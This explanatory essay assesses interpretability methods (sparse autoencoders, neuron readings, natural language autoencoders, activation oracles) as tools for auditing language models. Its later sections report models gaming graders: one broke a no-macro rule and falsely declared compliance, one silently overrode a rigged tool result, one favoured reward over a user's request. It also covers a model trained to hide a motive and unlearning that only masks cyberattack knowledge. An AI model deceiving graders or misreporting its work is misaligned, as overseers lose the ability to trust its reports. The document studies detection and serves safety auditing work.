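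Suppose that activations have only two numbers and that the dictionary has three directions, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). The activation (1.3, 1.6) equals 2·d₃ + 0.1·d₁, so it contains a lot of the third concept and a trace of the first. Using both features rebuilds the activation exactly, while using d₃ alone, at a strength of 2.06, leaves a squared error of 0.0064. If λ is 0.1, the loss is 0.2 with both features and about 0.106 with d₃ alone, so training favours using d₃ alone and the trace of the first concept is lost. If λ were 0.005, the SAE would keep it. The size of the penalty therefore determines how faint a concept can be before the SAE drops it.

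Real dictionaries are much larger. One standard SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, has about 65,000 features for activations of 2,304 numbers. That is too many to label by hand, so a language model reads the passages that activate each feature and writes a short description of what they have in common.

### What researchers hoped for

Anthropic (2023) turned to SAEs because, it argued, the neuron is not a natural unit for people to understand. It trained an SAE on a one-layer language model with 512 neurons and found features that made far more sense than the neurons. When it announced the paper, *Towards Monosemanticity*, the company hoped that features would eventually allow it to monitor and steer models from the inside, and described the next main obstacle as engineering rather than science. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* gives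 the safety motive: without understanding a network, it is hard to diagnose its failures or certify that it is safe.

The engineering went well at first. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* recounts that in 2024 Anthropic found features in a full-sized Claude model, and that when it boosted one for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude mentioned the bridge even in answers where it was irrelevant. This showed that boosting a feature could steer the model, but it didn't test whether SAEs could find concepts nobody had thought to look for, because anyone could have found a direction for the bridge by comparing text that mentions it with text that doesn't. An SAE would be most useful to an auditor who looked at the features active during a strange answer and noticed such an unexpected concept.

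### Plain probes usually detect better

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs help with a practical task, detecting harmful requests. They expected SAEs to have an advantage on unfamiliar data. If features correspond to the concepts a model uses, a classifier built from a few of them should not fit accidental patterns in the training data, while an ordinary probe, which uses every number in the activation, might.

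The team used Gemma 2 9B and trained on 4,046 prompts, with harmful requests from one public dataset and harmless ones from another. They added jailbreaks to some harmful prompts and made some dangerous-looking prompts harmless without removing the dangerous words, for instance by asking only how many words the text contained. The 3,850 test prompts came from other datasets and used jailbreaks and edits that were absent from training.

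An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on the new data. The best single SAE feature couldn't separate the training examples. Classifiers with about 20 features did well on familiar data but clearly worse on new data. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The plain probe was almost perfect on this test, so an SAE could have done worse but not much better. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues looked for conditions that would favour SAEs. They used 113 datasets and made the task harder, for example with few examples or many wrong labels. SAEs occasionally beat the other methods on individual datasets, but adding them to the methods a system could choose from did not consistently improve its results.

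Developers who already have probes face a similar question, which is whether an SAE adds anything. However, a team at Anthropic found a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting misuse of biology when it took each feature's highest value in the prompt. The advantage may have come from this pooling, because Kantamneni's team found that SAEs pooled this way don't systematically beat attention probes. Apollo Research also found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception.

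These results weaken the case that SAEs have an advantage over plain probes, at least for concepts that researchers can label. Because of them, the DeepMind team gave SAE research a lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in it.

### Concepts missing from the dictionary

Smith and colleagues suggest several reasons why a few SAE features would do worse than a plain probe. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of concepts in the model, or the SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly or not at all. To check for lost information, they trained linear probes on the SAE's rebuilt activations instead of the originals. The lost information mattered more on new data, where scores fell by 0.048, than on familiar test data, where they fell by 0.002.

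Nobody knows the full list of concepts in a real model, so nobody can count the ones a sparse autoencoder (SAE) misses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested SAEs on artificial activations generated from a known list of features. The SAEs recovered only 9% of the features.

If that 9% figure held for a real model, a search that found nothing would be very weak evidence of absence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model represents some dangerous goal, and that a search of the dictionary would find the goal only if the SAE had recovered it. With a 9% chance of recovery, finding nothing lowers the probability from 10% to about 9.2%. The figure for a real model could be higher or lower, because artificial activations contain only the structure that their designers put in. Training also favors common concepts over rare ones, because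 learning a common concept reduces the SAE's reconstruction error on more tokens. This is a problem for auditors, who probably care most about something the model does rarely.

### Labels that fit random networks

Researchers usually check feature labels automatically. One language model writes the label, a second model uses it to predict which new passages will activate the feature, and the score measures how accurate the predictions are. A high score shows that the label describes the text that activates the feature. Readers have often assumed it also shows that the feature is a concept the model being studied has learned and uses.

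*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports a simple test of this assumption. The researchers trained SAEs on Pythia models, a family of open language models, and on versions of the same models with random weights, which have learned nothing about language. In many settings, the SAEs trained on the random versions had label scores and reconstruction errors similar to those of the SAEs trained on the original models.

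A random network still receives different numbers for the words "bridge" and "Tuesday", so an SAE can find a direction that responds to one of them, and "the word bridge" is then an accurate label. The label describes a pattern in the input that the network has passed along. Korznikov and colleagues made a similar comparison within trained models and found that SAEs with some parts fixed at random values did about as well on standard tests as fully trained ones. Both results show that a good average label score is not evidence that SAE features in trained models are meaningful, though neither shows that the features are meaningless.

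Average scores can also mislead because, as Smith and colleagues at DeepMind point out, the usual score counts every feature equally, however often it is active. Imagine a dictionary of 10,000 features. Of these, 9,900 are each active on one token in 100,000 and have perfect labels, while the other 100 are each active on half of all tokens and cannot be interpreted. The dictionary would score 99%, but a typical token would activate about 50 uninterpretable features and usually no interpretable ones, so someone trying to interpret the model's activations would understand almost nothing. Smith and colleagues recommend weighting each feature by how often it is active. They found that two common designs produce features that are active on more than 10% of tokens and often seem uninterpretable.

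Individual labels can also be too narrow. According to *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, researchers in 2024 and 2025 found that a feature they thought meant "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection at all. Someone who sees such a feature activate learns much less than its label suggests. DeLeeuw and colleagues found the opposite fault in features labelled "deception", which were inactive during most of a model's lies.

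### Benchmarks that reward worse SAEs

SAE designers have tried to fix these faults one at a time, and they need a way to compare SAEs to know whether a fix works. Most use SAEBench, a standard collection of tests. In May 2026, Chanin audited these tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and concluded that two of them should not be used to evaluate SAEs.

Both failed tests involve removing a concept, which makes them especially relevant to safety. In spurious correlation removal (SCR), researchers train a deliberately biased probe, for instance on data in which all doctors are male. They switch off the SAE features most associated with gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. In targeted probe perturbation (TPP), they switch off the features tied to one category, such as one profession, and check whether this damages the probe for that category more than the probes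 for other categories.

Chanin first ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed, so all the variation in scores was noise. The table gives the average scores and the smallest difference between two SAEs that a single run of each could reliably detect.

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probes using one feature, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
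| Automatic label score | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 features switched off | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 features switched off | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 features switched off | 0.094 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 features switched off | 0.345 | 0.039 |

In the TPP test with 50 features, a single comparison between two SAEs is informative only if one scores almost twice as high as the other. Researchers could reduce this noise by repeating the test many times, but SCR and TPP have a worse problem. With 500 features switched off, scores on both tests fell as the SAE trained, as if training made it worse. On artificial data with known features, high SCR scores correlated with worse SAEs when many features were switched off.

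Chanin also trained four slightly different versions of one SAE design, three times each. The versions differed by more than random variation on only 7 of 34 measures, and four of those seven were measures of reconstruction. On many of the others, each of the three training runs produced a different winner, so a researcher who trained each version once would have picked the "best" one more or less at random.

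On the promise of stability, Alexander reports that different teams' feature maps of the same model disagreed, and Chanin's results suggest the usual tests could not have shown which map was better. The audit also weakens some evidence against SAEs and doesn't show that they are bad, since a poor SCR or TPP score means as little as a good one. The most reliable test Chanin found was the set of 113 probing datasets, which came from the team that had found no consistent advantage for SAEs.

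### Discovery instead of detection

Defenders of SAEs can accept most of this and reply that detection was the wrong test. A plain probe can only detect what its training data contains, whereas an SAE can reveal something unexpected. The SAE's dictionary doesn't have to be complete or perfectly labelled for this use. Even one good lead from a hundred features helps an investigator, who can check it by other means.

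The DeepMind team had a similar experience in the same project when one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts turned out to respond to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, while the harmful one consisted entirely of instructions. The team removed this and other formatting differences, which also helped the plain probe that later beat the SAE. They doubt they would have noticed the question marks with linear probes alone.

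Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods can expose the same kind of error. A researcher can run a linear probe over ordinary internet text and read the passages that score highest, much as Goodfire did with its cheating probe. This only partly answers the defenders, because it shows what an already trained probe has learned but doesn't help someone who has no labels and wants to know what else is in the model.

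The reply is reasonable, but it concedes a lot. A discovery tool can support the claim that a model has a certain fault, once someone has confirmed the lead, but not the claim that it has no faults, because that depends on completeness, where SAEs did worst. Anthropic's auditors use SAE features mainly to support claims that a fault exists. The company is also still developing the method, and its June *Circuits Updates* (2026) presents a new variant, the turn-averaged SAE. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the team behind the 113 datasets, also encourages work on better SAEs, as long as nobody mistakes hope for better ones for a belief that current ones are great.

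### Were neurons readable all along?

Researchers developed sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because individual neurons, the units inside the MLP part of each layer, seemed uninterpretable. Each neuron computes a single number a, its activation, and adds a·w to the residual stream, where w is a fixed vector specific to that neuron. In many current models, a can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so one neuron can serve two functions, one for each sign.

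The best-known unreadable neuron came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition model from 2014. It fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and in 2020 Nick Cammarata and colleagues presented it as evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata, now at Goodfire, withdrew that interpretation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) and argues that the neuron detects V shapes. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, it also fires for a bullet train's nose and a pool table's corner, and round shapes suppress it.

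The argument about language models is similar. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative sides separately and estimated that about 90% of these sides have one main function. Another 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixtures to neurons coming to detect additional, related patterns during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself".

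Part of the contrast with earlier work comes from changes in what was counted. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, and Mowshowitz warns in *I Can See Everything* that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. A fairer comparison uses the same model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata used modern AI tools to re-examine a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons and found that about 70% were judged to have one main meaning, with a sampling error of about four percentage points either way. It is unclear how much of the increase comes from better tools and how much from a looser standard for "one meaning".

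Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the idea is too generous. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* quotes him as calling the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". The "iy" neuron shows why the definition matters. Its history makes sense in retrospect, but someone who had labelled it "the letters iy" would not have predicted that it fires on "do it yourself". Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage depends on where one sets the cutoff, including how many weak firings one counts, and says that early readers wanted a rough number anyway.

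Testing whether a label predicts when a neuron fires avoids some of this argument, because the predictions can be checked. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, reports such tests on the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents experimented on each neuron and wrote a description of it. A second model then used the description to pick out passages that made the neuron fire, and it was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.

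Random text makes an easy test of a neuron's label. For a neuron that responds to Colorado, even the poor label "American geography" would do well, so a harder test would use passages about Utah. How often the neuron fires also matters. Suppose it fires in one passage in 1,000, and the label is wrong for 5% of the passages where it fires and 5% of those where it doesn't. The neuron will then fire in only about 2% of the passages the label picks out.

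Tigges and colleagues also removed neurons and replaced them with simulations based on the descriptions. For strong firings, the simulations repaired 73% of the damage that any such replacement could repair. This is better evidence than the detection score because it tests whether the description captures something the model uses. Switching off the weakest 92% of neuron firings raised the model's average prediction error by only 2.9%. That supports concentrating on strong firings, though an average over ordinary text could easily hide a rare behaviour that depends on weak ones. The team accepts that some neurons mix unrelated things.

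### The choice of dataset

People usually interpret a neuron by reading the passages that make it fire most strongly, and those passages depend on the collection they search. Suppose a neuron fires strongly on chess and even more strongly on legal contracts. It might look like a chess neuron in a collection of news and blogs, and like a contract neuron in a collection of business documents. Only a search of both would show the mixture. Bolukbasi and colleagues reported in 2021 that explanations of neurons change with the dataset. Neurons will therefore look tidier to a researcher who happens to choose a uniform collection. Labels for SAE features have the same weakness because researchers obtain them in the same way.

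One way to reduce the problem is to look at what a neuron does to the model as well as what makes it fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026) took this approach in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, during a fellowship at Anthropic. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it pushes the model towards the word "John". *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) had already produced descriptions of every neuron in this model that matched a human expert's on automatic measures, but its description of when this neuron fires doesn't mention John.

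Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at the same moment in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that each neuron has one meaning. A neuron could contribute one concept in legal documents and another in chess games without ever contributing both at once. Someone using it as a detector would still need to know which of the two had made it fire. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that even the neurons most strongly tied to a concept respond to others, but different concepts tend to make them fire at different strengths. If so, a detector could use a range of values instead of a single cut-off.

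### Neurons as detectors and controls

A neuron's usefulness matters more to a developer than its readability, and Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested usefulness separately in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons based on the passages that made them fire, their automatic descriptions and the words their outputs make more likely, so the method needed no labelled examples or extra training.

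The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAEs had much the same trouble with detection, but neurons take less compute because they don't require training a dictionary. A developer could use neurons to detect a new kind of misuse for which nobody has collected examples yet, then replace them with a probe once there are enough labelled cases. In steering, neurons did about as well as trained methods.

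Shone and Dunlap's work on hidden behaviours is closer to what SAEs were originally meant to do. They took models that researchers had deliberately given a fault through extra training, such as a backdoor that makes the model behave differently when its input contains a trigger. They compared each neuron in the altered model with the same neuron in the original, and used the differences to help an auditor find the hidden behaviour. The comparison is possible because a neuron keeps its place in the network during further training, so nobody has to match up two separately learned dictionaries. But it requires an earlier version of the model, and may reveal nothing if that version already had the fault.

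The most practically important finding concerns unlearning, a family of methods intended to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Shone and Dunlap examined 23 public models whose makers had tried to remove knowledge useful for cyberattacks. The models' accuracy on a standard test of 1,987 multiple-choice questions had dropped towards chance, a result a developer might well have cited in a safety case. Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) reports that 14 of the 23 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions the original model had answered correctly.

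That number came from comparing the probabilities that the models gave to the text of each possible answer, which a tester could do without looking at any activation. Neurons helped to explain it. In the models that looked cleanest on the standard test, certain neurons fired 20 to 100 times more strongly on cybersecurity text than before, and the noise they added disrupted the answer. In some of these models, restoring a small group of altered neurons brought the lost answers back, while restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. The knowledge was still there but blocked. Shone and Dunlap did not test whether the models could help anyone carry out an attack.

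### What depends on the basic unit

Besides single neurons and SAE features, the basic unit could be a group of neurons that tend to fire together. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025) reports that such groups steer models better than either SAE features or the difference in means. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's behaviour can be explained with as few MLP neurons as SAE features, and that about 100 neurons were enough to control its choices on a grammar task.

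Both sides may be right about different parts of the network. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that models compress extra concepts into the residual stream but not into their MLP neurons. The residual stream needs compression more because it has to carry information between all the layers, and compressing everything would create too much interference. If Linsefors is right, reading neurons directly makes sense, but a probe on the residual stream still picks up traces of other concepts, and Cammarata's results don't remove them.

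This dispute hardly affects ordinary probes. A developer fits a probe to labelled examples and measures its errors on other labelled examples, and neither step requires the probe's direction to be one of the model's basic parts. A given number of tests without a miss puts the same upper bound on a detector's miss rate whether the detector uses neurons, SAE features or any mixture of the two.

The dispute matters much more when a developer reports that nothing was found. A report that no deception feature was active is only as reliable as the SAE's dictionary of features. If SAEs divide a model's activity into the wrong features, deception might be spread over twenty of them with innocent labels. Neurons have an advantage here because everyone who studies a model gets the same fixed list of them, and none can be missing because a training run failed to find it. But the list covers only the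 MLPs, not the attention layers, and researchers have to interpret it again for each new model. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* reports that when researchers trained the same small model from five different random starting points, only 1–5% of neurons had close counterparts in the other versions.

An auditor with a complete list of well-labelled neurons would still not know what the neurons do together. Hindustan Times reports Nanda's example of a neuron for pointed objects that forms part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. The example is deliberately silly, since neither label would worry anyone. GPT-2 XL, tiny by current standards, has 307,200 neurons, which form about 47 billion pairs.

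## Translating activations into sentences

Labelled neurons and features give an investigator a list of concepts but don't show how the concepts fit together. Another approach is to train a language model to describe a whole activation in prose. Anthropic introduced one such tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), in May 2026 and has used it in pre-release audits and incident investigations. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had proposed a similar design in 2023.

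An NLA needs no labelled examples, and its descriptions can express things that no entry in an SAE's dictionary covers, such as a suspicion that a user's first language is Russian. But the descriptions can contain made-up details, which are easy to believe because the text is fluent.

### Training on reconstruction

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with three copies of one language model. The first, the target model, stays frozen and supplies the activations. The second, the activation verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector, with the activation inserted in place of one token. It writes an explanation of a few short paragraphs without seeing the original text. The third, the activation reconstructor, reads only the explanation and tries to rebuild the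 activation. Training minimises

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is the original activation and ĥ is the rebuilt one.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, while the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. The reward for each explanation is minus its reconstruction error, so training makes explanations with low error more likely. A further penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing from changing too much during training.

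The team measures success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − loss / (loss from always guessing the average activation)

The finished NLAs score between 0.6 and 0.8. At 0.7, the squared error is still 30% of what you would get by always guessing the average.

Plain copies of the model produce nonsense, because they have never received an activation from a middle layer in place of a word. The team therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. Training the verbalizer and reconstructor on these lists, as if they described the activations, brought the FVE to 0.3–0.4 before any reinforcement learning. The lists were guesses, because Claude saw only the text and not the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and that this introduces unknown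 biases.

### Why a good reconstruction can come with a false explanation

The loss rewards accurate reconstruction, whether or not the text is true. Suppose the verbalizer mentions a king called Jungjong whenever a passage is about Korea's Joseon dynasty, even if the passage names no king. The reconstructor can learn that "Jungjong" means "Joseon dynasty" and rebuild the activation accurately, while a human reader wrongly concludes that the passage mentions Jungjong.

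False details can also remain in an explanation because they don't increase the reconstruction error. If the activation is (3, 1) and the reconstructor returns (2.8, 1.1) with or without an invented quotation, the squared error is 0.05 either way. Only the limit on the explanation's length then favors leaving the quotation out. Omitting a faint or rare concept also adds little to the average error, even if the concept is a plan to deceive someone.

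The team looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the reconstructor wasn't relying on a code in the exact wording. But the test can't detect a false claim that works as a signal, because the claim's content, such as the name "Jungjong", survives rewording and translation.

Outside researchers have found what may be a real example in Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model. When Qwen was working out a multiplication, its NLA often described a different one, such as 2 × 8 = 16 when the next digit to write was 6. In 90.5% of cases, the result stated for the different multiplication had the same digit as Qwen's answer in the corresponding position, compared with 15% when the answers were shuffled. The explanation therefore carried accurate information about the digit, but a reader who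 took it literally would think Qwen was multiplying 2 by 8.

Another outside test on the same model changed the descriptions that Claude wrote for the first stage of training. When every description ended with the same call for the destruction of Carthage, reinforcement learning removed that sentence within 100 steps, because it took up space without helping the reconstructor. When the researchers had Claude write deliberately false descriptions, the resulting NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normally trained one, although more than 99% of its claims were implausible. Even in the normal NLA, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning.

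Those percentages come from a small model and a small training set. Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 makes far more plausible claims, yet its reconstruction score (FVE) is only 0.61. A developer therefore can't use this score to decide which of two NLAs produces more truthful explanations. Part of the reason may be that the last paragraph of an explanation usually describes the token the activation came from. An NLA trained on that paragraph alone scored 0.67, so most of the score may reflect information anyone can read in the transcript.

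### How often the explanations are right

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested explanations in five settings where they could predict some of what the activation should contain. Scores rose during NLA training on three Claude models, though sometimes only slightly, as when the Opus 4.6 NLA improved from 83% to 86% on one classification test. A language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so they are useful for comparing versions of an NLA but don't show that it reveals anything hidden.

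The team also had a smaller Claude model check individual claims against the original text. About 64% of claims about a passage's theme were plausible, compared with 28% about names and 24% about finer details. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, while writing quality declined.

Two signs help a little in identifying true claims. First, a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the explanations for neighbouring tokens. Recurrence protects against random inventions but not against a consistent bias, because the same verbalizer writes all the explanations. Second, removing a true claim tends to harm the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but this difference is too noisy to show whether any particular claim is true.

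Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), sensibly advises reading explanations for their themes and confirming findings by independent methods before fully trusting them. However, the measured error rates apply only to claims about the text, such as quotations, which an investigator can check against the transcript. If an explanation includes a made-up motive, the transcript may contain nothing to contradict it.

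Mathematics partly avoids this difficulty because a correct solution usually has recognisable intermediate steps. Outside researchers gave school competition problems to three open models, which had to answer immediately without showing their working. One explanation from Gemma 3 27B, for a problem asking for the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5), looked impressive because it contained the right formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer, 2.

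Such cases were rare. On the 123 easiest problems, the explanations seldom contained coherent working and did not reliably predict the model's answer. For Qwen2.5 7B, the rebuilt activations were generally less accurate than one well-chosen fixed vector used every time. The researchers also couldn't rule out that the verbalizer had recovered the question and answer and then made up the steps between them.

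### Editing an explanation to test it

Editing offers another check. Researchers change one idea in an explanation, pass both versions through the reconstructor, and steer the target model with the difference:

steering vector = reconstruction of edited text − reconstruction of original text

In one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The explanations suggested that it already planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The team edited the explanations, replacing the rabbit with a mouse, "habit" with "house" and carrots with cheese, and used the edits to steer the model. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" and often ended the line with "mouse" or "house", but the method worked only about half the time.

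The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the steering might simply have made that word more likely. A second test avoided this problem. A system prompt showed Opus 4.6 that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model then gave even numbers to a user who had asked for odd ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made the model give more odd numbers, and worked more effectively than a random vector. This is good evidence that the explanation captured something the model used. But the behaviour depends on small details of the prompt, and the team could not reproduce it through Claude's public interface.

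The outside maths test shows why the comparison with other vectors matters. Asked for the smallest n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite, Gemma answered 561. This is the smallest Carmichael number, a special kind of composite number, and the explanation suggested that Gemma was looking for one. When the researchers edited this misreading out of the explanation and steered with the difference, Gemma gave the correct answer, 6. They then tried the method on 65 problems where it seemed likely to work. Edits designed for a problem corrected 11 answers, but edits taken from a different problem corrected 10, so disturbing the activation at all was apparently enough to correct some answers.

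### The cost of a reading

Each explanation is about 500 tokens long. Gemma 3 27B uses about 54 billion operations per token, so reading one activation takes about 27 trillion operations, or about 2.5 billion times as many as a linear probe needs. Training also takes a lot of compute. The reinforcement learning for Gemma's NLA took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. An AI agent's transcript can easily exceed that, so investigators have to choose which passages to read. NLAs therefore can't replace a probe for monitoring everything a model does. If investigators choose passages because the text looks suspicious, they may also never read the activations behind text that looks innocent.

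### An audit for a hidden motive

Anthropic's most direct test of NLAs for safety is an auditing game. The target is a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers trained to have a hidden motive. They first trained it on documents about an invented University of Oxford study of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. According to these documents, all reward models share 52 odd preferences, such as favoring recipes that contain chocolate and penalizing advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained Haiku to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal that it was doing so.

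A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, plays the auditor. It can talk to the target and use whichever tools the researchers allow. It wins only if it discovers that the target knowingly exploits documented faults in reward models, which is the root cause of symptoms such as the chocolate.

In the hardest version, the auditor has no access to the training data. According to Anthropic, auditors with NLAs won 12–15% of the time, and auditors without NLAs won less than 3%, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the auditor asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate and found NLA explanations that connected it to known biases in reward models. Some explanations mentioned the Oxford study, which was not in the NLA's own training text.

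Two design choices may have made the experiment easier than a real audit. The team trained the NLA on a layer where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a later layer often mentioned individual preferences but did not reveal the overall motive. A developer investigating an unknown fault would not know which layer to choose. The team also revised the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, because the old rules had undervalued it. The change is defensible, but only auditors with tools that read internals can benefit from it.

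The verbalizer also began as a copy of the altered Haiku, so its own weights contained some information about the invented study. This helps in finding the motive, and a developer auditing a real model would also start from a copy of that model. But when an explanation mentions the study, the information may have come from the verbalizer's weights rather than from the activation.

A tool that succeeds 12–15% of the time can be valuable for generating leads. If attempts were independent, ten of them would have a 72–80% chance of finding the motive at least once. Investigators would still have to recognise the correct report among the wrong ones, but they could search the training data for evidence of a claim as specific as "the model learned this from a study of reward models".

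An audit that finds no such motive is weak evidence that none exists. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has one. If the auditor detects it 13% of the time and never reports one in a model without it, a clean audit lowers the chance only to about 9%. Ten clean audits would lower it to 2–3% if they were independent, but they aren't independent if all ten use an NLA trained on the wrong layer. The rates also come from one deliberately altered model, so they may not apply to a motive that arises on its own.

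NLAs also raised auditors' success rate when the auditors could search the full training data. When auditors could search only the text from the first stage, they often found the invented study there with a simple search, and NLAs gave no benefit. NLAs also did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that auditors found. They mainly helped auditors trace behaviours they had already noticed to their causes.

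### Asking questions about an activation

An investigator may prefer to ask a specific question about an activation. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) trained a second language model to answer questions about a target model's activations, using conversations in which the answers were already known. For example, an instruction tells the target model to talk about quantum mechanics, and the second model has to work out the topic from an activation taken later in the conversation. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) developed this into general-purpose models that take any question in ordinary language.

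Anthropic describes activation oracles as a non-mechanistic alternative to its main approach, which breaks activations into meaningful units. Training an oracle requires questions with known answers, whereas an NLA can learn from any text. Nobody can supply known answers about a model's secret intentions, so a developer who asks an oracle about those intentions relies on it to generalise from easier questions.

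*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the public oracles that read Qwen3's activations often gave answers too vague to be proved wrong, and gave confident but made-up details when asked for specifics. Many apparent successes could be explained by text inversion. Most of an oracle's training consists of predicting words near an activation, so it can reconstruct the nearby text and answer from that. Such answers give the investigator no information beyond what is already in the transcript.

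The question can also influence the answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simply rewording the question shifted the scores by about ten points in either direction. When asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle produced a made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

An NLA isn't given a question that could hint at the answer, so if its explanations mention Russian, that is stronger evidence than an oracle's "yes" to "Does the model think the user is Russian?" But an investigator can't direct an NLA to the question that matters. An explanation may leave out deception just because the verbalizer used its limited space for something else.

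### Tracing faults to their causes

The Russian example comes from Anthropic's pre-release audit of Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English messages in another language. The team studied five transcripts, in which the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each, the explanations mentioned the eventual language well before the model used it, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages.

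In the Russian case, the message mentioned vodka, but this did not seem to be why the model answered in Russian. Explanations referred to Russian before the word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the team changed "vodka" to "champagne". The team suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the data.

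This is the best confirmed of the practical uses, because the evidence exists independently of the NLA. But only retraining the model without those examples would fully establish that they caused the fault. The task also suited the NLA, because its explanations only had to be right about a broad theme, Russian, and people worked out the rest.

In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve a sum with a software tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that it had relied on an answer it worked out beforehand. The team confirmed this with an attribution graph, a method that estimates how much each SAE feature contributes to an output. The explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave the answer. The team took this to mean that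 the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive the user. The graph supports the explanation of how the model got its answer, but it doesn't establish what the model intended.

The evidence about motive is also weaker in a case from the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The model was told not to use macros, which are small automated scripts, but it used one and added a line declaring that it had used none. The NLA explanations described this line as a trick to mislead the grader. Anyone can verify from the code that the model broke the rule and made a false declaration. The claim that it did so to fool a grader is plausible but depends mainly on the NLA. The experiment with even and odd numbers suggests that NLAs can detect thoughts about rewards, but it used a different model and a much simpler task.

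### Internal evidence in incident investigations

In its September 2026 assessment of the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic used NLAs to check whether Claude Mythos 5 believed its statements that its environment was simulated. The model made such statements in 234 actions during the PyPI incident. For 44 of these (19%), the NLA explanations described the environment as real, although the nearby text did not question the simulation. For instance, when the model wrote about a simulated payment page, the NLA described a real one.

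The investigators also used a simpler tool, the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. Signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" appeared at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar control text.

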